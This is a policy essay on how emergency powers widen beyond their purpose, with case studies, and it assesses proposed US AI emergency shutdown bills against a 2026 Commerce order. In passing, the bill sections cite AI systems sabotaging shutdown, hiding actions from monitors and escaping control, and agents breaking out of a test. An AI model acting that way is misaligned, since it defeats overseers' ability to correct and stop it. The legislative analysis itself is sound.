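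The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had by then been collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk since October 2001, on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve the programme under section 215. It argued that analysts could find a terrorist's unknown contacts only by searching a large and complete set of records, so the whole set was relevant even though nearly every record in it concerned someone innocent. The judge, who heard only from the government, agreed. Large telephone companies then handed over the numbers, times and lengths of their customers' calls every day, but not what was said. The court renewed its orders about every 90 days.

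The court allowed analysts to search only for numbers they reasonably suspected of a link to a terrorist group, and to follow the chain of contacts up to three steps from each. They searched for about 300 numbers in 2012. But in 2009 the government had told the court that the NSA was checking each day's new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard. The court then required the NSA to ask permission for each search until the court was satisfied that the agency had fixed the problem. The secret oversight worked to some extent, but it took almost three years to find the fault and depended on the government to report it.

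Congress was a much weaker check. It renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The government had prepared classified summaries of the programme for members, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share the summary with the rest of the House. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the programme, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government interpreted the law, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining what he meant.

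In June 2013 the *Guardian* published one of the orders, obtained from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. No judge of the secret court wrote an opinion explaining why the statute allowed bulk collection until that August. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, concluded by three votes to two that it did not. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The two dissenters stressed that many judges had approved the programme. A federal appeals court agreed in May 2015 that the statute did not allow bulk collection. A month later Congress ended bulk collection under section 215 and left the records with the telephone companies.

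The official purpose remained counterterrorism throughout. The government changed the meaning of "relevant" so that it could take the records of millions of customers, not just those of people connected with an investigation. A clause restricting the power to fighting terrorism would not have prevented this.

The British government widened a power with even less interpretation. Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984, the law that privatised British Telecom, allowed ministers to give telephone companies directions in the interests of national security. Ministers could withhold a direction from Parliament if they thought publishing it would harm national security, and the companies had to keep it secret. From 1998 ministers used the section to obtain communications data in bulk for the intelligence agencies. In 2000 Parliament passed a detailed law on official access to such data, but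 ministers kept using the older, vaguer section.

The government acknowledged the practice only in November 2015, when it published a draft law to replace section 94. The campaign group Privacy International had already brought a case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies. In October 2016 the tribunal ruled that the wording of section 94 authorised the collection under domestic law. But it also found that the arrangements had breached the right to privacy for 17 years, because people could not have known about them and supervision had been inadequate.

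Bulk collection may well have been useful. David Anderson, then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, found in 2016 that it had helped the agencies in counterterrorism and counter-espionage. Parliament then turned the creep into an open extension by authorising bulk collection in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, with approval by a judge. The EU's highest court later ruled that collection under the old section had broken EU law. The agencies' evidence that the data was useful would have been just as relevant if ministers had asked Parliament in 1998.

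Unpublished "is informed" letters make something similar possible for AI. Commerce can develop its own view of what counts as an export through a series of these letters, and no judge will examine that view if the companies comply quietly. The secrecy is less complete than in the surveillance cases, where customers didn't know that the NSA had their call records. A company that receives a letter usually knows that it has lost a product or a customer, and it can say so.

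### Reuse of data or capacity

During an emergency, a government may build a database or a tool that the public accepts for one purpose. Other officials who already have general powers to demand information can then use the database without any new law, and perhaps without anyone deciding that its purpose should change.

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app, in March 2020. Users' phones recorded which other users were nearby over Bluetooth and kept the records for 25 days. If someone tested positive for COVID-19, health officials could ask for the records and warn that person's contacts. The government later gave out tokens that did the same job. In June 2020 the minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, promised that the data was "purely for contact tracing".

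On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, replied that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data for an investigation. The government changed the app's privacy statement the same day. By then almost four in five residents had the app or a token. Balakrishnan told parliament that he had not thought of the Code when he made his promise, and that the police had used the data once, in a murder case.

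If his explanation is accurate, nobody planned to widen the power. The health ministry had designed a system for one purpose, and a much older law overrode the promise. The reuse also threatened contact tracing itself, which works only if many people take part, because someone who has reason to avoid the police may now leave the phone at home. Ministers argued that the police should not have to ignore data that could help them solve a murder or find a kidnapped child.

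Parliament changed the law on 2 February 2021, less than a month later. The amendment restricted police use of contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious crime, including terrorism, murder, kidnapping and serious sexual offences. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000 or two years in prison. The government also had to stop collecting the data and delete it once the pandemic was over. The police had much narrower access than the Code had given them, though still more than Balakrishnan had promised. Under Koops's test, the change in purpose was creep until the question in parliament and an open extension from February onwards.

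Access, staff and computing power provided for one purpose can likewise be reused for another. A government that gets early access to a model to test its safeguards also learns what the model could do for its own intelligence agencies. Developers may agree to provide staff or computing power for safety research but then have little control over which office uses them. A promise to use the access only for safety would be easy to get around if, as in Singapore, another law let a different agency demand the results.

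### New targets

Governments can also use a power against new people while its text and stated purpose stay the same. This is easiest when the law covers anyone who endangers public order, and the specific threat appears only in the speeches made when it passed. Each order against an individual then has to satisfy the law's broad wording, not the reason the legislature voted for the law.

On 13 November 2015 terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency that night under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian War. A week later parliament extended the emergency for three months, with only six votes against it in the National Assembly. It also amended the clause that lets the interior minister confine people to a particular place. The minister had previously needed to show that a person's activities were dangerous, but the amended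 clause, which did not mention terrorism, required only serious reasons to think that the person's behaviour threatened security and public order.

Paris was to host the United Nations climate conference from 30 November. In the last week of November, less than two weeks after the attacks, the interior minister, Bernard Cazeneuve, confined at least 24 climate activists. Typical orders required them to stay in their own town, report to the police three times a day and remain at home overnight until 12 December, the day after the conference was due to end. Nobody accused them of links to the attackers. Cazeneuve said they had been violent at earlier demonstrations and had refused to respect the state of emergency. Much of the evidence consisted of unsigned notes from the intelligence services.

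The government had a serious argument that the police, busy protecting the country from another attack, could hardly spare officers for riots at a conference attended by more than a hundred heads of state and government. Confining a few people who might start a riot would leave more officers to guard against terrorists. France's highest administrative court accepted this reasoning on 11 December and held that the minister could confine people over a danger different from the one that had caused the emergency.

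The argument has no obvious limit, however. Almost anything that needs policing, such as a strike or a football match, takes officers away from counterterrorism, so an emergency declared over one threat could justify action against people who have nothing to do with it. Parliament had voted openly for the new wording, though in a debate about terrorists, and the orders were public enough for the activists to challenge them. The orders were still creep in Koops's sense, because nobody had asked parliament whether an emergency declared after a massacre should also be used to manage protests. Critics made a similar complaint in 2026, when the Pentagon used a law about sabotage by adversaries to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

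### Powers that kept to their purpose

All of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can show how a power widens, but not how often. If governments granted 200 emergency powers and ten of them widened, someone who studied only those ten would describe much the same pattern as if all 200 had widened. These cases are therefore not enough to answer Posner and Vermeule's doubts that emergency powers keep expanding.

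Some powers have kept their original purpose for a long time. In 1973 Sweden passed a law allowing surveillance of foreigners it considered members of terrorist organisations but could not safely deport. The police could tap their telephones with a court's permission. The law usually applied to no more than three people a year, according to the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the law to Swedish citizens but decided against it. A second inquiry rejected a wider power in 1989, although it recognised that terrorist attacks remained frequent.

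The restriction held until 2007. After the attacks in New York, London and Madrid, the government proposed preventive surveillance of a much wider group. It argued that this was not a significant departure, because the law on deportable foreigners already allowed such measures. Legislators had accepted that law in 1973 only as an exception, but the government now used it as evidence that the practice was normal. A further law in 2012 gave the police access to stored communications data that would be particularly important for their work, without requiring a specific level of suspicion.

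Naarttijärvi also describes what he calls safeguard rollbacks, in which a power keeps its purpose but loses its protections. The 2007 law required particular reasons to assume that a specific person would commit a serious crime. An evaluation found this hard to prove, and in 2015 parliament lowered the standard to a significant risk. When Sweden began to collect signals from fibre-optic cables in 2008, it did not let the police direct the collection. It gave them that right in 2013, but barred them from receiving reports on matters under criminal investigation. It removed that bar in 2019, but still restricted how investigators could use the reports. Officials had treated each safeguard as a defect because it limited what they could do.

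The Defense Production Act has also narrowed in some ways. Its original powers over wages, prices and consumer credit ended in 1953. Presidents apparently did not use its funding powers between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s. According to an Army War College history, the synthetic-fuel programme of the 1970s ended when President Reagan defunded and sold off the corporation that ran it. Levin finds that the government still uses the Act's priority orders mostly for defence. One recent use of the Act was close to what Congress wanted in 1950. In June 2026 Trump invoked it to deal with bottlenecks in munitions production during the war against Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

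Australia's contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, is a useful comparison with Singapore's. In May 2020, within weeks of the launch, parliament made it a crime to use the app's data for almost anything except contact tracing, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Intelligence agencies accidentally collected some of the data while gathering other information, but their watchdog reported that year that it had found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. The law partly explains this apparent lack of misuse, but the app also found very few contacts that health workers had missed, so the data may have been of little use to anyone.

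### What a fair sample would need

A fair sample would come from a list of emergency powers compiled without regard to what happened to them later. A researcher could list every emergency power that a group of countries granted over, say, thirty years, including those never used or soon repealed, and choose some at random. A list of emergency laws still in force, such as the one US senators compiled in the 1970s, would be unsuitable because it leaves out the powers that ended.

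For each power, the researcher would record the first official reason given in the bill, the debate or the order, then check at fixed intervals whether the power's purpose, targets, tools or duration had grown. The answer could depend on the date of the check, since Sweden's surveillance power would have counted as a success in 1989 and a failure in 2007. The researcher would also record whether a legislature had openly approved each extension, to avoid counting debated changes as creep. Ordinary laws grow too, so the results would mean little without a comparison group of laws passed in calm times.

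Secret powers would still be hard to study. A researcher looking at section 94 in 2010 would have found an obscure clause that ministers seemed to use rarely. Researchers should therefore record whether a secret power kept to its purpose as unknown, rather than assume that it did. Informal pressure on companies would be even harder to sample.

Collecting better data while a power is in use is part of the remedy. In a collection introduced by Straub (2023), Ralf Poscher and Michael Kilchling call for empirical monitoring of state surveillance measures. The same approach would work for other powers if governments kept a register of every order, its stated reason and its target.

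The French emergency shows what such a register could add. In the first three months, the government confined about 400 people, roughly one in sixteen of whom were known climate activists. This suggests that most confinements were not aimed at the climate movement, but it does not show that the rest were related to terrorism. Finding out would require comparing the reasons given in all 400 orders with the reason parliament had been given for the power.

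## Limits on what an emergency power may reach

Legislators can make an emergency power harder to widen by specifying in advance what must happen before officials can use it, which tools they may use and whom they may burden. These limits on scope matter most in the first days, before any time limit takes effect. In July 2026 members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary stop a frontier model, but neither had become law by the start of December. That October the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed limits on what state governors may do in an AI emergency.

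### The two bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test excludes a newly released model, which earned nothing the year before. CISA could correct this, since it would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year, but it could also use those rules to extend its own power to smaller companies.

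The Secretary could act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
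- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could, for example, order the company to cut off certain users or shut the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check, on site if necessary. The company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force during that time. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would have 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

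The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, so the power would not restrain the government's own use of a dangerous model.

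Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act covers harm that has not happened yet. It also covers models still in training or used only in-house. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination and a final order after a written finding. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison.

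### An objective trigger

A trigger is objective if two people with opposing interests could both check whether it has been met. Without such a trigger, officials can act on a scare. Cato cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity. It argues that neither public anxiety nor a developer's own warning should be enough without independent scrutiny. A suitable trigger, it suggests, might be an AI system disrupting the power grid. A clause could read:

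> The Secretary may issue an order only if, outside a controlled test, a named AI system has killed or seriously injured at least ten people, caused more than $100 million in damage, or broken into computers that its developer does not control.

The Kill Switch Act's clause on deaths and damage comes close to this, because investigators can count deaths and estimate losses. But its clause on loss of control covers any unintended goal, however small the harm, so an AI office assistant that began booking unwanted meetings could in theory qualify. The FRONTIER Act sets a high bar for severity but a low one for timing. It defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", which can include a risk that has been present for years.

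An objective trigger makes officials wait. Under the clause above, they could not stop a model that gave real help with making a pathogen until someone had used that help to hurt people.

### An independent finding

Even a precise trigger gives little protection if the official who wants to act also decides whether the facts meet it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did both. House members then had to ask it for the factual basis of its "unacceptable risk" finding and for its technical evaluation, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The company is no neutral judge either, because it knows the system best but loses money if an order is issued. Cato suggests a finding by a technical body independent of that company. It does not ask for independence from the governor, who could then choose a body likely to agree. Stronger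 wording would exclude both:

> No order takes effect until a standing technical panel certifies in writing that the system meets the trigger. Neither the Secretary nor any developer may appoint, pay or dismiss the panel's members.

The FRONTIER Act contains the beginnings of such a system. The largest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations licensed by Commerce. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), an organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But the Secretary could act without a referral. The Secretary would also have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but would appoint that person and would not need their agreement. A technical assessment would be compulsory only if the Secretary had published methods for making one, so the Secretary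 could avoid the duty by publishing none.

This is probably the slowest of the conditions. The panel would need access to the model and members who understand it, many of whom will have worked for a developer. An American president would probably object to a panel that he cannot dismiss and that can veto a cabinet secretary. A weaker version would let the Secretary overrule the panel, but only by publishing the panel's opinion and the reasons for rejecting it. Even this version would have helped in June, when outsiders could not tell whether Commerce's own testers supported the order.

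### A closed list of tools, with the mildest first

Cato points out that many state emergency laws were written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, and let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer property. It wants legislatures to specify which powers apply to AI incidents and to exclude the most sweeping ones. The exclusions would also address Forethought's concern that a government could use an emergency to acquire a powerful model for itself.

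The Kill Switch Act names four actions. A company might have to stop the system from producing answers, end all access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut it down. But the bill says only that an order "may include" these, so the list is open. The department could argue that it may also order a company to retrain a model or hand over its weights, although a court might reply that Congress meant only measures of a similar kind. A closed list would settle the question:

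> The Secretary may order a developer to take one or more of these steps and no others: slow the system, disable a capability, suspend access, shut the system down, and preserve its weights and records. This section gives no power to take possession of a system or to have it changed for the government's use.

A list of permitted steps may omit one that an unusual incident requires. For instance, if a model had copied itself onto someone else's computers, shutting down the developer's own version would not stop the copy.

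Officials should also begin with the mildest measure that would work. The Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider a graduated scale when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do. The scale runs from slowing a system, to disabling one capability, to suspending the system or shutting it down. It also includes moving an operation that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. That would ease the concern about business continuity raised in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026).

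The emergency clause itself requires only action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A shutdown could be in proportion to a grave incident even if disabling one capability would have ended the danger just as well. A further sentence would cover this:

> The Secretary must choose the mildest listed measure that would stop the harm, and must say why each milder one would fail.

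Starting with a milder measure can waste time. If officials only slow down an agent that is attacking a hospital, the attack continues. The wording above therefore lets them go straight to a shutdown if they can explain why.

A mild measure is also possible only if the company has built the controls for it. The June order became a total ban because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. This is a strong argument for the other half of the Kill Switch Act, which requires companies to maintain controls over individual accounts as well as a full shutdown. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that no law now guarantees that developers can shut down a malfunctioning system at all.

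### A named system, not a class of persons

An order should name the system that poses the danger and should not cut people off merely because of the group they belong to. Otherwise it burdens people unconnected to the danger, as the June order did with Anthropic's foreign engineers. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

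> An order names the model and version it covers. It may treat users differently based on what they have done or whether the developer has verified them, but not based on their nationality, religion or political opinion.

Forbidding emergency orders from distinguishing between users would backfire, because letting trusted organisations keep a model is milder than taking it away from everyone. The FRONTIER Act allows restrictions on "categories of persons", which makes narrower orders possible. But it does not say which categories are off limits, so a ban on all foreigners would fit its wording. Ruling out nationality also has a drawback, since nationality is sometimes the quickest available sign of a real danger, such as a foreign intelligence service. Without it, officials would have to identify the particular buyers they feared.

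Naming a model in an order can also invite evasion, because a company might alter the model slightly and release it under a new name. The FRONTIER Act therefore extends an order to modified versions and to any later model trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. Covering modified versions is sensible, but the rule on later models could include a developer's whole next generation if the developer used its current model to help train the new ones. An order about a fault in one model would then apply to its successors without any new finding about them.

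### Written reasons within hours

When officials don't explain why they acted, the company cannot repair the fault that concerned them, and outsiders cannot later tell whether officials kept to their original reason. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Sen. Gillibrand's office criticizes Commerce for acting in June on "an undisclosed national security concern", which people later described as a narrow way past the model's safeguards. Writing down a reason need not take long. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government's fear of foreign military use a factual basis in the public record, so Lutnick could probably have stated at least that much the same evening.

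> The order states the facts the Secretary relies on, the test the system failed, and the repair that would end the order. If part of this must stay secret, the developer receives a full version within 24 hours and the public receives a summary within seven days.

The FRONTIER Act is the better bill on this condition. Every order under it, even a provisional one, would have to describe the dangerous conduct or circumstances "with reasonable particularity", state the criteria for lifting the restrictions, and describe a repair if one would work. The Kill Switch Act would require only a report to Congress, with no deadline and no right for the company to see it.

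Drafting takes time, and a description of an unrepaired weakness helps attackers find it. The FRONTIER Act deals with the security problem by letting the Secretary redact a published order and explain the redaction. But it requires publication only of final orders, renewals and rescissions, so the public might never read a provisional order that lapsed after 45 days.

### No reuse and no retaliation

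Officials can use an order as leverage to obtain things that have nothing to do with the danger, and Anthropic's promises in June included computing power for government research. Information can be diverted too. Under the Kill Switch Act, CISA could inspect a company's premises and read its technical records. The bill exempts that information from public-records laws, but does not stop the department from passing it to an intelligence agency. A clause against both kinds of reuse could read:

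> Officials may use information obtained under this section only to issue, enforce or review an order, even if another law allows or requires other uses. They may not set any condition for ending an order except removal of the danger stated in it.

The phrase about other laws is there because an older statute overrode the Singapore government's promise about contact-tracing data. The FRONTIER Act would also limit leverage by requiring the Secretary to lift an order once the company met the stated criteria or the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that had met the criteria could therefore demand that the order be lifted instead of negotiating for it, although the Secretary would still judge whether the danger had passed.

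A strict ban would sometimes block useful cooperation. Inspectors who came across evidence of an unrelated murder plot could not pass it on unless the legislature had listed exceptions. A company that sincerely wanted to offer more testing would have to wait until the order ended, though its offer would then look more voluntary.

Officials could also use an order to punish a company for what it has said. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in March during its dispute with the Pentagon, accuses the executive of an "unlawful campaign of retaliation". This is the company's allegation, and it predates the export order by three months. The First Amendment already forbids officials to punish protected speech, but motives are hard to prove. A statute can help by changing who has to prove what:

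> The Secretary may not issue, extend or widen an order because of a developer's public statements, political activity or proposed contract terms. If an order closely follows a dispute over any of these, the Secretary must show that a comparable system would have received the same order.

A company that expected an order could abuse this clause by starting a public quarrel first. Officials must also remain free to use a developer's own warnings as evidence, such as Anthropic's statement that its first Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly. That exception, however, gives developers a reason to say less about their models' dangers. Neither bill has a clause on speech.

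### Threats that a narrow trigger misses

The main objection to these conditions is that legislators write triggers around the last incident, and the next threat may not fit them. The Kill Switch Act may not even cover the incidents that came before it. Its sponsors said it was meant to address both the attack on Hugging Face and the abilities that led Commerce to restrict Anthropic's models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

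But a covered incident must happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The department could reply that the test ended when the agents broke out, since the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. Anthropic's case fits even less well, because a way past a model's safeguards is not in itself one of the four kinds of incident. The Secretary therefore could not have ordered anything under the Act based on Amazon's report.

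One reply is to add a general power that lasts too briefly to do much harm. Officials could act against any serious danger for, say, 72 hours, after which the order would end unless an independent panel confirmed the danger. Cato says that none of its reforms would prevent a governor from responding in the first hours of a real crisis. That is true of its time limits, but requiring an independent finding before the governor acts could prevent such a response unless the law makes an exception, and Cato does not propose one. The FRONTIER Act makes one by letting the Secretary issue a provisional order without a technical assessment. The Secretary could not issue a second one against the same activity unless the facts had materially changed.

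Its 45-day limit is far too long to meet the objection, though. The June order lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic made all its promises within that time. Even 72 hours would be long enough to force a company to hand over its weights. Nobody can reverse a handover, so a general power should include only measures that a company can undo. The panel would also have little evidence after three days and might confirm an order out of caution.

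Another reply is to define the trigger by effects instead of technology. If the law refers to deaths, damage and break-ins, legislators do not have to predict what kind of AI will cause them. The Kill Switch Act does this only in part, because its coverage still depends on a system's computing costs, and a dangerous model may one day be cheap to train. The greater weakness is that officials cannot act until the harm has happened. Even then, estimates of damage can take weeks, and investigators may disagree about whether the AI system caused it. The FRONTIER Act avoids the wait by also counting foreseeable effects, but an official has to forecast those, so the trigger again depends heavily on the official's judgment.

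A legislature could combine the replies by requiring effects before a lasting order and granting a short general power to issue reversible ones. This arrangement would still miss a model that had hurt no one and whose danger nobody could demonstrate within three days. Anyone who expects sudden and hidden dangers will find that gap too large, and for them a wider trigger is a reasonable choice if the other conditions hold.

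Strict conditions may also push officials towards looser laws. The Kill Switch Act would not stop Commerce from sending another "is informed" letter. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable. But in June Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and he could argue that this is a different ground. Congress could close that gap by applying the conditions to any executive order that takes a frontier model off the American market, whatever reason officials give. Such a rule would need exceptions for ordinary product and competition law.

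### The Kill Switch Act and the June order compared

The table's entries for the Act are based on its text, and those for the June order on Lutnick's letter, the provisions he cited and the settlement that followed. The comparison is imperfect because the Act is only a proposal, and officials using it might do better or worse than its text requires.

| Condition | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | June 2026 order |
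|---|---|---|
| Objective trigger | **Partly met.** (g)(5)(B) counts deaths and damage, but (g)(7) covers any unintended goal | **Absent.** 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b) requires only an "unacceptable risk" |
| Independent finding | **Absent.** Under (c)(1) the Secretary decides after consulting other officials | **Absent.** Under § 744.22(b) Commerce makes the finding itself |
| Closed list of tools | **Partly met.** (b)(1)(A) lists four actions, but under (c)(1) an order "may include" them | **Partly met.** § 744.22(b) allows only a licence requirement, but 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) allows "interim controls" |
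| Mildest measure first | **Partly met.** (c)(1) requires proportion; the graduated scale in (b)(2)(A) is only for consideration | **Absent.** Neither provision requires it, though Sacks says officials first asked for a repair |
| Named system, not a class of persons | **Met.** (c)(1) concerns one company's incident; (b)(1)(A)(iii) suspends users for the risk they pose | **Partly met.** The letter named two models but covered every "foreign person" |
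| Written reasons within hours | **Partly met.** (c)(4) requires a report to Congress, with no deadline | **Partly met.** The letter cited legal grounds and a risk, but no supporting facts |
| No reuse of data or leverage | **Absent.** (f) limits public disclosure, not official use | **Absent.** Neither provision forbids it, and the settlement covered future models |
| No action because of speech | **Absent.** No clause; only the First Amendment applies | **Absent.** No clause; only the First Amendment applies |

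The Act does better than the June order on three conditions and no worse on the others. A sentence or two would close each of its gaps, except the one concerning the independent panel.

Congress has had little time to close them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 26 November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the House doesn't, he will have to introduce it again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation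 In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November and is also in committee. Politico reported that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, according to a summary in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The reported changes concern state laws, incident reporting and AI systems that help build their successors, but not the emergency power.

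## How temporary powers last, and what makes them end

The June 2026 order had no end date. It ended after 18 days because Lutnick withdrew it, but the law would have let him keep it in force much longer. Limits on an order's scope do little to limit how long it lasts, since even a narrow order can outlast the danger that prompted it. Most emergency powers end only when the official who holds them gives them up or a legislature takes them away, and neither happens often.

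### Why officials keep powers they no longer need

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs traced the growth of the American government through two world wars, the Depression and other crises. In his account, government expands in a crisis and contracts afterwards, but not all the way back to where it would have been without the crisis. He called this a ratchet. He was more interested in the government's authority than in its spending. A crisis leaves behind agencies, statutes, court rulings and a public used to controls. In March 1933, for instance, President Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a law Congress had passed in 1917 to stop trade with wartime enemies.

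Higgs explains why a crisis leaves the government larger, but an official's reasons for keeping a particular power have more to do with blame. Suppose ending a power carries a 1 per cent risk of an attack that would do 1,000 units of harm, which is an expected harm of 10. Keeping it does the public 50 units of harm, through lost privacy, trade or useful products, so the public would gain 40 if the power ended. But the official who ended it would be blamed for an attack, so she counts all 10 units of that expected harm. The harm from keeping the power falls on many people who may never connect it with her. She counts only a tenth of it, or 5, and therefore keeps the power.

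She can be honest and right about the risk and still keep the power. If she felt more than a fifth of the public's cost of keeping it, she would end it. She would also end it if she felt only a tenth of both costs, because she would then compare a cost of 1 for ending it with a cost of 5 for keeping it. But if the risk of an attack were 10 per cent, the expected cost of ending the power would be 100, and the public would be better off keeping it too. The fact that a power has lasted a long time therefore does not prove that anyone has made a mistake.

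Julie Myers Wood worked at the Treasury on the sanctions that followed the attacks of September 2001. In *The Emergency That Was Never Lifted* (Wood, 2026), she writes that nobody decided the sanctions should be permanent (the passage appears in Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Renewal continued, she says, because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic."

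The June order fits the pattern badly. It burdened one company and its customers, who knew whom to blame, and Lutnick dropped it within three weeks. The asymmetry should be strongest where the burden is spread thinly or hidden. If so, a ban on a popular AI product is less likely to last than an arrangement few people notice, such as Anthropic's promise to give the government early access to its future models.

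### How France kept its emergency measures

An official can also end an emergency without giving up the powers that came with it. The French parliament extended the state of emergency of November 2015 six times. The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Emmanuel Macron signed milder versions of its main measures into ordinary law.

Under the emergency, the interior minister could confine people to their homes for up to 12 hours a day and make them report to the police three times a day. Under the 2017 law, he could forbid them to leave an area no smaller than their own town and make them report once a day, for up to 12 months in total. Police searches now needed a judge's permission. The law also let officials close places of worship for up to six months and set up security zones around events. Officials could use these measures only to prevent terrorism. The emergency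 law had no such restriction, and the government had used it against climate activists.

Parliament set the new measures to expire on 31 December 2020. It extended them by seven months during the pandemic, then made them permanent in July 2021.

The case for the 2017 law was reasonable. France had suffered further attacks, including one in Nice that killed 86 people, and ending the emergency without a new law would have taken tools away from the police. The new measures were also narrower than the old ones, and by Koops's test this was an open extension, because parliament debated it and voted. Yet the time limit on the declaration did not prevent measures that began as a response to one night's attacks from becoming a permanent part of French law within six years. In terms of the sum above, the government could take credit for ending the emergency without the risk of ending the powers.

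### Half a century of American emergencies

In 1976, the US Congress tried to stop temporary emergency powers from lasting indefinitely. According to the journalist Becky Little, a Senate committee formed in 1973 had found four outdated emergencies still in force: Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, one of President Truman's and two of President Nixon's. The National Emergencies Act ended all four and introduced a rule that emergencies must be renewed each year.

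The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026, of which at least 47 were still in force. These were about 13 years old on average, and 24 were more than ten years old. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis in Tehran. The status of a few recent orders is unclear, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force at 48.

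The president renews an emergency by publishing a short notice. Some experts consider this a formality, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. In September 2026, when Trump renewed the emergency over the 2001 attacks, he wrote in the notice that "the terrorist threat continues." *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) points out that in January he had extended his own energy emergency for a year with no further explanation. Even a missed renewal may change nothing. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, an emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the notice came late. The president then renewed it as usual.

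The 1976 Act also let Congress end an emergency against the president's wishes through a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only through a measure that both chambers pass and then present to the president. A concurrent resolution could therefore no longer end an emergency, and in 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

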